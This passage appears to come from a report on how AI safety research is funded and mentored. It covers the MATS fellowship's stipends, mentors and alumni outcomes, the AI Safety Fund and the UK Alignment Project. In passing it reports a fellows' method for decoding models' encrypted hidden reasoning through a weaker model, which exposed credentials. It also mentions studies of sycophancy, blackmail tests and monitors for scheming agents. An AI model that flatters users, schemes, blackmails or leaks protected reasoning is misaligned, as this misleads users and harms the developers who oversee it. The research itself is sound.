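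MATS is therefore much less vulnerable to a change of plan at one lab than the recipients of OpenAI's Superalignment grants were. A lab could withdraw its mentors, which would close their streams, but it could not stop the programme by withholding money, as Coefficient Giving probably could. Coefficient Giving also has a say in the research, since Jake Mendel, one of its programme officers for technical AI safety, is listed as a MATS mentor.

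MATS lists four board members, including Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, and the AI programme director of Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors. None of the four works at a frontier lab. Shlegeris also mentors fellows, and Redwood hires some of them, so he has an interest in the programme as both a supervisor and an employer.

### Twelve weeks, and usually much longer

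The next cohort runs for 12 weeks from 19 January 2027. According to MATS, fellows will receive $6,400 a month, up from $5,000 in autumn 2026. They can spend up to $8,000 a month on computing, or up to $16,000 in the technical tracks, which is slightly more than Anthropic provides for its fellows' research. Week for week, the stipend is about two-fifths of Anthropic's, but MATS also pays for housing, most meals and travel.

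MATS can arrange J-1 visas for foreign fellows in Berkeley, and it says roughly half its fellows are international. Anthropic does not sponsor visas for its own fellows, so MATS lets Anthropic's researchers supervise people who could not have joined the company's programme. If a MATS fellow does well, Anthropic can then sponsor a visa for a permanent job.

Every fellow has a research manager as well as a mentor. MATS has at least 28 research managers, including a former diplomat, an actuary and a man who spent seven years analysing data for a baseball team. They meet most fellows weekly and do much the same job as Constellation's managers do for Astra. A fellow who has fallen behind may not want to admit it to the mentor whose reference they need, but can tell the manager instead.

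Fellows submit a research plan halfway through and present their results at a symposium in the final weeks. Most then stay for an extension. MATS says that 75 of the 98 people in the summer 2025 cohort did so. It now funds extensions of 6 to 12 months and accepts about 80 per cent of those who apply. A fellow who takes an extension spends at least nine months in the programme, more than twice as long as a standard placement at Anthropic.

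Fellows used to be less sure of getting the extension. In spring 2024, scholars, as MATS then called its fellows, needed a mentor's endorsement and a research plan that outside reviewers approved to qualify. They also had to find their own funding, generally from Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to people working on AI risk. Of the 50 who applied, 36 got in.

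### Where the mentors work

MATS often names the organisations its mentors come from, but it does not publish a count by employer. Its list of confirmed mentors for winter 2026, in MATS's *Neel Nanda stream applications due August 29*, contains 46 names without affiliations. Published profiles and programme lists identify the 2026 employers of 16 of them:

| Employer | Mentors | Type |
|---|---|---|
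| Anthropic | 5 | Frontier lab |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | Frontier lab |
| OpenAI | 1 | Frontier lab |
| AI Futures Project | 3 | Independent field |
| Apollo Research | 1 | Independent field |
| METR | 1 | Independent field |
| Redwood Research | 1 | Independent field |
| Timaeus | 1 | Independent field |
| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | 1 | Independent field |

Eight of the 16 work at labs. The other 30 are also a mixture, including Victoria Krakovna and Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind and Stephen Casper, who is known for his work at MIT. Probably about half of the whole list worked at labs, whereas only 3 of the 45 mentors on Astra's list work at frontier labs.

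Anthropic is the most visible lab at MATS. In 2026 it had its own stream with 11 mentors. MATS's *Anthropic* lists them, including the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, Ethan Perez, and Kyle Fish, who leads the company's work on model welfare. A single application goes to all 11 mentors.

The labs' share of MATS mentors may be falling as the programme adds subjects. Its biosecurity mentors work at Coefficient Giving, Oxford and small biotechnology companies, and its founding track draws on people who run organisations. The labs' overall share could therefore fall even if they supervised as many experimental researchers as before.

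At least four of the 46 winter mentors had been MATS fellows: Marius Hobbhahn, Jesse Hoogland, Thomas Larsen and Nina Panickssery. Of these four, only Panickssery works at a frontier lab. If former fellows keep returning as mentors, the programme will produce some of the supervisors it needs.

### From the application to a possible job

Selection for the January 2027 cohort ran from August to November. Applicants first described their background, answered short questions, named two referees and took a 20-minute reasoning test, according to MATS. Those who advanced in the empirical track then took tests of their research judgement and technical skill, including a coding assessment of three to five hours. After that they could apply to as many streams as they liked, in order of preference.

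The mentors then read the applications to their own streams, held interviews, set further tests and ranked the people they wanted. Some mentors ask applicants for a lot of work. According to MATS, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has required about 12 hours of research as part of the application.

In the summer 2026 round, mentors ranked fewer than a quarter of the applicants who passed central screening, and two-thirds of those ranked received an offer.

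MATS combines mentors' and applicants' rankings and sends each successful applicant a single offer, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. Someone whom both Anthropic and Redwood want therefore has to choose between them in advance by ranking one stream above the other. These rankings give MATS a record of who wanted a lab mentor before the programme began, which it could use to find out whether lab mentors draw people towards the labs or mostly attract people who were already heading there.

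Nanda also runs a trial before choosing his fellows. For summer 2026, MATS (2025) offered about 32 of his applicants five weeks of online training and research, after which he would take about eight into the full programme. His colleague Arthur Conmy planned to interview some of the rest for his own stream. Mentoring on this scale takes a lot of a senior researcher's time, and Nanda has now worked with about 60 MATS fellows.

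The Anthropic stream opens with a session in which researchers pitch projects, and fellows can also propose their own. Fellows try out projects for about a week before stating their preferences, and from the second week they work with whoever pitched the project they were given. MATS also describes a "megastream" in which researchers from Redwood, OpenAI and other organisations pitch at the same session, though Anthropic runs it. A fellow who joins that stream can end up with a mentor from a nonprofit.

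Each step costs the lab something and gives it something in return:

| Step | What the lab gives | What the lab gains |
|---|---|---|
| Central screening | Almost nothing, as MATS does the work | A pool of candidates who have passed several tests |
| Ranking | Time for reading, interviews and work tests | Its own researchers' choice of fellows |
| Main programme | Project ideas and at least an hour of supervision a week | Full-time work on a question its staff care about |
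| Extension | More supervision, usually less often | A finished paper and a longer look at the fellow |
| Reference | A mentor's honest opinion | Little directly, since the fellow may use it elsewhere |
| Hiring | A salary | A colleague whose work it already knows |

A mentor who meets a fellow for the minimum of one hour a week spends 12 hours in meetings over the programme, while the fellow works 480 hours on the project. Most mentors surely spend more time than that, because they also read drafts and answer messages. The lab still gets a good deal of research for its time, and it doesn't pay the stipend or most of the computing costs. In a technical track, the stipend and computing can come to $67,200 over 12 weeks, plus housing. Anthropic spends about $127,000 on the stipend and research budget of a fellow in its own four-month programme.

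In effect, Coefficient Giving is paying for a trial period from which a frontier lab can recruit, though fellows don't commit to joining the lab. The money may still be well spent if the research is public and useful, or if the fellow goes elsewhere. A lab researcher's good opinion can also help a fellow get a job at a nonprofit, because employers told MATS they rely heavily on references.

MATS says that people in the Anthropic stream "often" find long-term positions at places such as Anthropic, Redwood and OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI are frontier labs, but the statement gives no proportions.

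Fellows have published research that embarrasses the labs despite working with them. In August 2026 the MATS fellows Alexander Panfilov and Joachim Schaeffer, with six colleagues, described a way to read the hidden reasoning of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Those companies send a model's step-by-step reasoning to the customer in encrypted form. The researchers passed the encrypted text to a weaker model from the same company and got it to write out the contents. They decoded 315,320 blocks of reasoning that developers had unknowingly left in public code, and found 182 passwords or other credentials. They told the companies before publishing.

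In an earlier study, the MATS fellow Meg Tong worked with Perez and other researchers on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. All five leading assistants they tested showed it, partly because human judges, and models trained to imitate them, sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. The finding applied to the method that labs were using to train their products, so labs had as much reason as their critics to want the study.

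### What former fellows reported in 2024

In the first half of 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts, which ran between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023. It received 72 replies, a response rate of 46 per cent, which implies about 157 alumni in all. Of those who replied, 49 per cent were working or interning on alignment or control and another 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently. Together, these two groups made up 78 per cent of respondents, or about 56 people, which is 36 per cent of all alumni from those cohorts. The survey does not show what the people who did not reply were doing.

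"Independently" here means without an employer, usually on a grant. These researchers belong to the independent field, but not always by choice or for long. One respondent had been applying for safety jobs for years and found short-term grants too stressful. Another called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome".

The survey does not separate labs from other employers. When a reader asked how many alumni had gone on to work at labs in any role, MATS replied that people on the labs' safety teams had generally chosen the alignment category. It also said it was finding out where each former fellow worked, mostly from public information, and would publish the results separately, but it does not appear to have done so.

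MATS described the alumni who said they were working on AI capabilities. It first listed five, then removed two who had not completed the programme during the survey period. Of the other three, one worked on "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", and another was on Anthropic's pretraining team. Pretraining is the first main stage of building a language model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text. The third was at a start-up incubator, working on companies meant to improve AI safety, which most people would not call capabilities work.

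Only one of the three replied in time to be included in MATS's statistics, so the published share is 1.4 per cent. With all three it would be about 4 per cent. Both figures are low, which should somewhat reassure anyone who worries that safety training mainly supplies the labs with people to build stronger models. But people who had left safety research may have been less willing to answer, and neither figure includes safety staff at labs, who matter much more to the size of the independent field.

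Sixty-eight per cent of MATS alumni had published alignment research during or after the programme, though most often as a post on the forum LessWrong. Most said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Only 8 per cent thought the programme had made their publication much better. MATS seems to have helped people get research done more than it improved research they would have done anyway.

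MATS fellows valued their peers slightly more than their mentors. Eighty-two per cent said the other fellows were the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, compared with 72 per cent for mentorship. The most helpful mentors were experienced and had time to spare, and several were safety researchers at labs. The least helpful mentors had little time or little mentoring experience.

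Not everyone benefited. One respondent said MATS had made them feel they had no place in the AI safety community. Another thought they probably would not have gone into technical research without MATS, and was unsure whether the change was for the better. A third, about to join Evan Hubinger's team at Anthropic, wrote that they would "pause my PhD for the foreseeable future". If that PhD was in AI safety, a university lost a researcher to a lab after MATS, though the respondent might have made the same move without the program.

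### The 2024 extension

In a smaller follow-up with more detail about jobs, MATS contacted the 36 scholars from its spring 2024 extension about five months after they finished. Of the 18 who replied, 11 (61 per cent) were working full-time on AI safety and another four were doing some safety work.

A third of the respondents were doing independent research and 22 per cent were studying for a PhD. One person, or 6 per cent, worked at a technical safety organisation, and another had co-founded one, Decode Research. Three people, or 17 per cent, had no job. MATS considered this a partial failure on its part and planned to offer more career coaching. With so few respondents, a single person changes any of these shares by 5 or 6 percentage points.

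Most of the scholars had hoped to join a frontier lab. MATS found no clear case of someone with that plan succeeding, and the one person who did join a lab was not working on safety. Some scholars worried that labs asked for three to five years of engineering experience. Several scholars doing independent research were still looking for a permanent position. At that time MATS was adding to the number of independent researchers, partly because the labs were not hiring its graduates.

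Five months was probably too soon to judge. Sara Price told MATS, for the same follow-up, that the extension might be the most valuable part of the programme because it gave her more time to explore on her own. By 2026 she was leading Anthropic's work on alignment training and was one of the 11 mentors in its MATS stream. She might have counted as part of the independent field at the end of 2024, but would now count as working at a lab. Some of the other scholars have presumably also moved between the two since then.

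### More recent figures

MATS now publishes its results mainly as single percentages in its calls for applications:

| When published | Participants so far | Share working in the field | Whom the share covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the summer 2026 round | 446 | About 80% | "Alumni" |
| June 2026 | Over 500 | 80% | People who graduated before 2025 |
| After applications closed for winter 2027 | 631 | 75% | People who graduated before 2026 |

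The drop from 80 to 75 per cent may reflect a change in who was counted rather than worse outcomes for recent fellows. MATS (2026) applied the 80 per cent figure only to people who graduated before 2025. The 75 per cent figure includes 2025 graduates, many of whom went straight into an extension and have had little time to look for a job.

If the 446 fellows were everyone who had finished by the end of 2025, 75 per cent of them would be about 335 people, or between 8 and 17 per cent of the field on Kidd's estimate of its size. This share is an upper limit on what MATS has added, since Kidd says the programme mostly speeds up people who were already entering the field.

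There is still no breakdown of how many MATS alumni went to labs and how many to other employers. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* lists 28 organisations and research groups that have taken on its alumni. Four are large AI companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta) and 24 are nonprofits, smaller companies, government bodies or university groups. But Anthropic may have hired dozens of alumni and some of the others only one each, so the list does not show where most alumni went. MATS could show this by publishing the number of alumni at each organisation, and it said in 2024 that it was already collecting the information.

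Around 10 per cent of MATS alumni have co-founded a safety organisation. MATS counts more than 30 organisations and research teams, including Apollo Research, Timaeus, Simplex and Leap Labs. Some are companies that sell products. Some founders have since moved on. Quentin Feuillade-Montixi co-founded PRISM Eval, which built a system for provoking bad behaviour in models, and has since started another company. Thomas Larsen left a nonprofit to found the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and is now at the AI Futures Project.

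### Four fellows with the same mentor

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic mentored four of the alumni whom MATS features most prominently. Two of them founded independent organisations and two joined Anthropic.

Marius Hobbhahn worked with him in winter 2022–23 and wrote about interpretability. Hobbhahn had studied for a doctorate in machine learning and had already done alignment research on his own. At MATS he met the people with whom he founded Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests whether AI models deceive their users. He said Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". He explained that founders need to trust one another and that the programme let them watch each other work for months before they committed to anything.

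Apollo now employs MATS alumni, and Hobbhahn has become a mentor. One of his fellows, a software engineer who had left a physics doctorate years earlier, worked with him on monitoring AI models and is now a research manager at MATS. An Anthropic researcher's time thus helped create Apollo, an organisation outside the labs, and Apollo has trained at least one more person who stayed outside them.

Jesse Hoogland, who had the same mentor in the same winter, is now executive director of Timaeus, which studies how a model's abilities and internal structure develop during training. The response about Timaeus in the 2024 survey was more cautious than Hobbhahn's. The respondent thought something like Timaeus's research programme would probably have appeared without MATS, but more than a year later.

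Nina Panickssery took the more direct route, joining Anthropic as a research scientist after MATS. In summer 2023 she worked with Hubinger on steering Llama 2, a Meta model whose weights anyone could download. She and her colleagues built steering vectors from pairs of examples that did and did not show a certain behaviour, a method close to the one Venhoff later used on reasoning models. Their paper won an award at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. Since joining Anthropic, she has mentored new researchers there and through other programmes.

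Her paper was public, used a public model and would have impressed many employers besides Anthropic. Independent researchers may have gained a useful technique from it, as they may have from some of the work by Anthropic's own fellows, even though she did not join them.

Johannes Treutlein's case is harder to classify. In summer 2022 he worked with Hubinger, who was then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so a programme evaluator would have recorded a nonprofit mentor. Treutlein then began a doctorate at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which would have counted as a success for research outside the labs. Hubinger meanwhile moved to Anthropic, where Treutlein has also worked since 2024, on stress-testing alignment research.

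## Pooled funds with lab money

In a pooled fund, labs contribute cash and another body chooses who receives it, whereas at MATS labs help choose the fellows but contribute almost no cash. Pooled funding should, in theory, let researchers use a lab's money without taking on its priorities. The two main examples are the AI Safety Fund, which four AI companies set up with several philanthropists, and the Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs.

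### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the fund in October 2023 through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they had founded. It has more than $10 million. The philanthropic donors were Jaan Tallinn, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and Eric Schmidt, who also helped pay for OpenAI's Superalignment grants. The donors do not seem to have published how much each gave. AllMind's *OpenAI Nonprofit Gave $7.5 Million in 2024 Before Restructuring*, an automatic summary of a news story, puts the 2024 contribution from OpenAI's nonprofit at $1 million.

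The companies left management of the fund to the Meridian Institute, a US nonprofit independent of the labs. According to Meridian's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023), the institute would still draw on the "technical and operational expertise" of the Forum's member companies, and would set up an advisory board to guide the fund's strategy.

For the first round, in April 2024, the fund approached researchers directly instead of holding an open competition. It wanted new ways to test frontier models for dangerous abilities, and it paid only for research on models that companies had already deployed, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. The fund supported the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity group SecureBio completed in early 2025. The test assesses whether a model could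 help someone carry out dangerous virology work, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*.

The second round was open to anyone with a proposal on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents or synthetic content. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, the fund received more than 100 proposals and awarded over $5 million to 11 grantees, an average of roughly $450,000 each. Four are universities, and the rest are nonprofits and companies. Apollo Research is building monitors that watch AI agents for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. Morgan State University is comparing how people perform in cybersecurity work with and without AI tools.

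Judging by their titles, six of the 11 projects are evaluations, benchmarks or red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), and none is on interpretability. The Forum says only that the projects came through "a rigorous review process", without naming the reviewers or giving their criteria.

### The labs' industry body takes over

In May 2025, Meridian Institute (2025) announced that it was winding down because of a financial crisis, and the Forum took over the AI Safety Fund. In a notice on the fund's website, the managers presented the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" as one benefit of the move.

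On paper, the change brought the fund closer to its donors. An industry body that the labs created now manages their money and picks the recipients, so the funding is arm's-length only in the loose sense that no single lab makes the choice.

It is harder to tell whether the change affected who received grants. The last call for proposals closed in January 2025, so the second cohort's topics date from Meridian's time, but it is unclear whether Meridian or the Forum made the final choices. Some of the winning projects could embarrass the donors, since a good monitor for scheming might catch one of their own agents. This suggests that the labs did not simply reward friendly research.

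The Forum's plans for the remaining money will be better evidence. It intends to support "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks", according to its *AI Safety Fund* page, which listed no third round by August 2026. The fund must have less than about $5 million left, so a narrow focus is reasonable, but the Forum now has to decide which bottlenecks are urgent.

### The Alignment Project

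AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million. Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences were among the first backers. OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined in February 2026, bringing the total to £27 million (about $36 million), which is a lot for this field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of such work, spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the year before the launch.

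The AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, which is fewer than one in 13 of all applications and almost three in five of those shortlisted. If AISI awarded the whole £27 million, the average grant was £450,000 (about $600,000), three times the average Superalignment grant.

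AISI first checked that each applicant was eligible and financially sound. AISI researchers, acting as "research sponsors", then scored a short project outline for relevance, feasibility, novelty, practical use and the strength of the team. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed one week for both steps. Reviewing 800 outlines in that time would have meant about 160 every working day, even faster than OpenAI's schedule for the Superalignment grants. AISI may have taken longer than it planned.

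Shortlisted applicants spent three or four weeks improving their proposals and budgets with a research sponsor, so a clumsy first draft did not necessarily rule out a good idea. A separate panel then assessed the full applications, and a selection board made the final decisions. AISI kept the sponsors off the panel because they might have favoured the projects they had helped to develop.

One of the grants went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It is developing Scientist AI, a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language, which should make the reasoning easier for people to inspect. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk that it will deceive people or pursue hidden aims. The system also tracks where its information came from and how much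 to trust it.

Bengio is also one of seven advisers who guide the Alignment Project's research focus. AISI's rules required it to consider conflicts of interest, and there is no public sign that he influenced the award to LawZero. But leading researchers often have several roles in a field this small, so conflicts can arise even when no lab is involved in the decision.

The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, senior professors who are unlikely candidates for a four-month fellowship at a lab, lead another project. They study how rules and information affect people's incentives, and are applying the same tools to AI. One part of the project models how a system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time. Another concerns memory. A developer can deliberately make an AI system forget something, which an employer cannot do with an employee, and this may offer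 new ways to control the system.

### What the lab donors can influence

OpenAI contributed $7.5 million (£5.6 million), about a fifth of the total. At the average grant size, that would pay for 12 projects. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the money would not influence the selection process and would only allow AISI to fund more of the projects that reviewers had already approved. The timing supports this, since OpenAI was not among the original backers and announced its contribution when AISI announced the winners.

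OpenAI also said that labs are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and a great deal of computing, but have no such advantage in many other areas. It wanted to fund outsiders because independent teams can develop theories that would still matter if today's main alignment methods stopped working. The grants for economists and mathematicians fit this reasoning better than the AI Safety Fund's grants, most of which pay for tests of current models.

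OpenAI's assurance applies only to its own money in that round. AISI told applicants that each funder could review and score proposals by its own criteria. Anthropic had backed the project from the start, so it could apparently have read the proposals in 2025. Neither AISI nor Anthropic seems to have said whether Anthropic did. Some applicants would welcome the attention, but others might hesitate to send an unpublished idea to a company with hundreds of researchers who could pursue it faster.

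AISI set the research agenda, requiring projects to address either how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try to, or how to design systems that do not attempt them. AISI gave the most detail on subjects its own teams had worked on, such as scalable oversight, but applicants could propose others. Most of the seven advisers are academics, and one, Sydney Levine, is a researcher at Google DeepMind, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

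| | AI Safety Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Over $10 million | Over £27 million (about $36 million) |
| AI companies among the donors | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon Web Services |
| Who sets the agenda | At first Meridian, with advisers; now the Forum | AISI, with outside advisers |
| Who sees the proposals | Reviewers whom the Forum has not named | AISI researchers, a separate panel and any funder that wishes to |
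| Who supervises grantees | No published arrangement | AISI researchers, usually in a monthly call |
| Further rounds | Narrow projects with the remaining money | No similar round likely in 2026 |

The Alignment Project is the better example of arm's-length funding, mainly because a government body runs it and lab staff do not supervise the grantees. It has also published far more about how it judges proposals.

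### The missing second round

The AI Security Institute (AISI) originally promised a second round for summer 2026. By August, it had updated its page *The Alignment Project* to say that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it still expected to offer other academic grants. AISI gave no reason on the page.

The departure of several key people may have contributed. In June 2026 Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, and other members of the team that had run the Alignment Project left to found a nonprofit called Resolution with researchers from Timaeus. Resolution has since received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, more than four times the Alignment Project's budget, according to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Of that, $52 million is conditional on hiring and computing needs. Resolution plans to pass on a small part of the money to outside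 researchers, so some of the people who ran the Alignment Project may soon be making grants again, but without lab money.

Resolution's founders do not plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring. In *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, they acknowledge that recruiting experienced researchers may leave fewer opportunities for junior ones, because other new organisations also need experienced researchers to start a team.

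Pooling money should make researchers less dependent on any one company than recipients of the Superalignment grants were, but both funds have been vulnerable to changes at the organisations that ran them. Meridian ran out of money, and AISI lost staff. The Forum took until December 2025 to announce the results of AI Safety Fund calls that had closed by January, although the winners may have heard earlier.

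### Jobs at universities and nonprofits

Unlike a lab fellowship, a grant to an institution can create a job there. The Alignment Project pays the salaries of doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers on funded projects, usually for 6 to 24 months. A postdoc on a two-year project has six times as long as an Anthropic fellow to develop a line of research, and stays in the independent field throughout.

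If a full-time researcher costs £100,000 a year with overheads, £27 million would buy 270 years of work. On Kidd's estimate of the field's size, that is 7 to 14 per cent of the work safety researchers do in a year. The money must add less than that, since some of it pays for computing and some recipients were already working on alignment.

The grants may matter most where they bring in new supervisors. Stanford students who want to study alignment now have three more professors to approach. Benjamin Van Roy is building a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system. He and Ramesh Johari are also working with John Duchi on what data AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*.

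Nonprofits can use the money in a similar way. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, the safety organisation FAR.AI names the AI Safety Fund among the main supporters of an expansion that includes its research team. Four other funders also contributed to it, so nobody can say which jobs the labs' money paid for.

Newcomers will find it hard to get one of these grants themselves. The lead applicant to the Alignment Project needs an employment contract with the institution that receives the money, which rules out most doctoral students. The AI Security Institute was willing to match independent researchers with a host, but it warned career changers in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that it was less likely to approve people who had not already delivered work in the field. It also refused to pay for training, because it expected teams to have the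 skills they needed. A software engineer who wants to learn alignment research would do better to apply for a fellowship or for a job with someone who has won a grant.

A postdoc job funded by an AISI grant may be insecure. AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after the grantee has reported on agreed milestones. A university can pay a postdoc while it waits for the money, but a new nonprofit with little in the bank may struggle to. If the lead researcher moves to another university, the funding agreement ends, and the postdoc's salary could end with it. The grants also do not cover a full four-year doctorate.

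Supervision is another weakness. An Alignment Project grantee typically speaks to an AISI researcher once a month, far less often than a fellow speaks to a mentor. A postdoc may see a professor every day, but that professor could be an economist or statistician who is new to alignment. The AISI researcher can fill some of the gaps, but monthly calls are too infrequent to catch most mistakes before they waste weeks of work.

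The grants also don't offer an obvious next job, since no lab employee follows a grantee's work. AISI's sponsors get to know the grantees, and AISI advertises its own vacancies on the Alignment Project's website, so a few may move into government research. The lack of a direct route to a lab partly helps the independent field, because fewer people will leave as soon as they have been trained, but it is less welcome to the researchers. The longest projects from the first round should finish in early 2028, and unless AISI or another funder offers more money by then, the people hired for them may well apply to the labs.

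## Who chooses the research topics

A lab can influence independent safety research without hiring any independent researchers. Most newcomers learn safety research by working on a question proposed by someone more experienced, and at MATS and in the labs' own fellowships, that person often works for a lab. Fellows who later join a nonprofit or a university bring the methods and interests they developed during the fellowship. Labs have less opportunity for this kind of influence through arm's-length grants, such as the Alignment Project's.

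### From a mentor's list to a speciality

Mentors first influence the choice of topics through their lists of projects. MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team* lists 18 OpenAI employees as likely mentors for one stream, and most of their fellows will work on something that "fits into the mentors' ongoing research". One possible project is an automatic reviewer that decides whether a coding agent may have extra permissions. Another MATS mentor offers projects on training data, including one on whether a model becomes safer if developers leave in some harmful text instead of filtering it all out.

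Applicants then decide which projects to pursue, and they have good reason to choose what a mentor already likes. OpenAI's mentors tell them that a specific interest shared with one or two mentors matters more than a broad interest in safety. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) is one applicant's account of spending 22 hours applying to MATS, 13 of them on particular streams, without getting a place. A round can attract more than 2,000 applicants, so mentors probably influence what is read and practised by many people they never supervise.

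People with their own research ideas can still be admitted, but only if a mentor wants to supervise the project. According to the same applicant, some fellows devise a project while applying, and others discuss one with the mentor after admission.

A researcher's first project probably has a lasting effect, because the next employer will look at the paper and reference it produces. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* warns newcomers that they will probably need several part-time fellowships in a row to get a first strong result. It recommends starting with SPAR, an unpaid online programme that accepts about 20 per cent of people who apply to three to five projects. Someone who sticks with one topic has more to show the next mentor than someone who switches, so a researcher who picks a topic because SPAR happens to offer it could stay with it until their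 first job. No published figures seem to show how often this happens.

Some fellows later supervise others, and their careers suggest that an early topic need not determine later work. Marius Hobbhahn moved from interpretability to testing models for deception, and later supervised work on monitoring. Constantin Venhoff, however, has kept to interpretability since his OpenAI grant.

### What the fellowships offer

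In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, published in December 2026, Pranjal Garg examined which subjects four programmes were offering to newcomers. He had spent months reading mentors' pages as an applicant and came to see each project as a bet on what the next researchers should learn. He collected projects and mentor streams from the public lists of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp, and labelled each with research themes. Pivotal is a nine-week, full-time fellowship in London, and AI Safety Camp participants work in small project teams. The first theme in his findings is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a model's computations.

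Lists of projects show what newcomers can apply for, which may differ from what they end up doing. One listing can also represent much more research than another. OpenAI's 18 mentors share a single MATS stream, while a SPAR project may have one mentor. The four programmes Garg covers exclude the fellowships that Anthropic and OpenAI run themselves, where the labs have the most control over topics.

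A count of projects by theme alone also cannot show how much the labs influence the choice of topics. Interpretability is popular at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but the independent organisations Goodfire and Timaeus work on it too. Measuring the labs' influence would require sorting projects by the mentor's employer as well, then comparing lab mentors with others in the same programme. If both groups offered much the same mix of topics, the labs would be an unlikely cause of it. If lab mentors offered far more projects on coding agents, for example, a programme that recruited more of them would change what its fellows learn. The comparison would be tedious but feasible, because MATS's mentor profiles give employers and interests.

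Mentors outside the labs offer some quite different subjects. SPAR listed a project for spring 2026 with Janika Schmitt of Sentinel Bio, in which participants would study three to five sets of rules on dangerous goods, such as explosives, to judge whether screening orders for synthetic DNA is likely to work. In another, with Katja Grace of AI Impacts, they would look for patterns in four rounds of a survey of AI experts.

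Programmes with lab mentors can also include policy work. According to *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*, Pivotal has mentors from Google DeepMind, government and several nonprofits, and its fellows can work on technical safety, governance or biosecurity. Most fellows write a paper or report of 10 to 20 pages. GovAI's *DC Fall Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2026) describes a programme that gives fellows more freedom, in which they carry out an AI governance project "of their choice" with a supervisor.

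| Programme | Who usually proposes the topic | What the participant decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows Program | Anthropic researchers, after admission | Which pitch to take up and how to develop it |
| OpenAI stream at MATS | OpenAI staff | Which mentors' interests to match |
| SPAR | Mentors, in a public list | Which projects to apply for |
| AI Safety Camp | People who need not be established mentors, subject to the organisers' approval | Which team to join |
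| GovAI's Washington fellowship | The fellow | The question itself, with a supervisor's guidance |

Organisers' views can affect which topics are chosen even where there are no senior mentors. In a forum discussion of *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, a former participant was impressed by recent projects that established mentors had not proposed. But the camp's two organisers held different beliefs about AI risk, so they had split the camp into two streams, and each organiser could accept projects into their own stream.

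### Do lab mentors narrow the field?

One objection to lab mentoring is that it favours experiments on today's language models and subjects useful to the lab over theory, governance and criticism of the labs. OpenAI's stream at MATS partly fits this description. Its mentors list eight groups of example projects, of which seven are experiments or engineering and one is conceptual.

Several of the examples are close to OpenAI's products. Fellows could test the checks that stop people from misusing the service through throwaway accounts, or build coding workflows that "productionize safety research". Their final output can be production-quality software instead of a paper. Such work may prevent real misuse, but a university hiring a postdoc will learn less about a fellow from an improved account check than from a publication.

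OpenAI offers conceptual projects as well as experiments, on automated AI research, the concentration of power and its model spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The company has a direct interest in these subjects. If AI concentrates power among a few people, some of them may well work at OpenAI, and a fellow who concludes that the company should have less power will still need a reference from someone who works there.

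Lab mentors have been quite willing to let fellows criticise the labs' models, as the blackmail tests by Anthropic's fellows showed. But none of the stream's example projects investigates how a company behaves, such as whether OpenAI gives its safety teams the computing power it promises them. It would be odd to expect OpenAI to propose such a project. The field needs mentors elsewhere for these questions, and Astra's strategy and governance stream is a more natural place for them.

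The emphasis on experiments also comes partly from how short the fellowships are. A fellow has a few months to produce something that will impress an employer, and an experiment on an existing model is more likely to be ready in time than a new theory. Redwood Research and Apollo Research, which are outside the labs, also run many experiments on current models. Even without mentors from the labs, short fellowships would probably produce more experiments than theory.

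Lab staff can reply that they know which problems matter in practice. Maja Trebacz, one of the OpenAI mentors, works on oversight systems that the company already uses internally and in its coding product. She is likely to know which mistakes such a system makes in daily use, while an outsider might spend months on a failure that rarely occurs. This is a good argument for letting her choose a project on coding agents, but a much weaker one when the research is about whether OpenAI should release a system at all.

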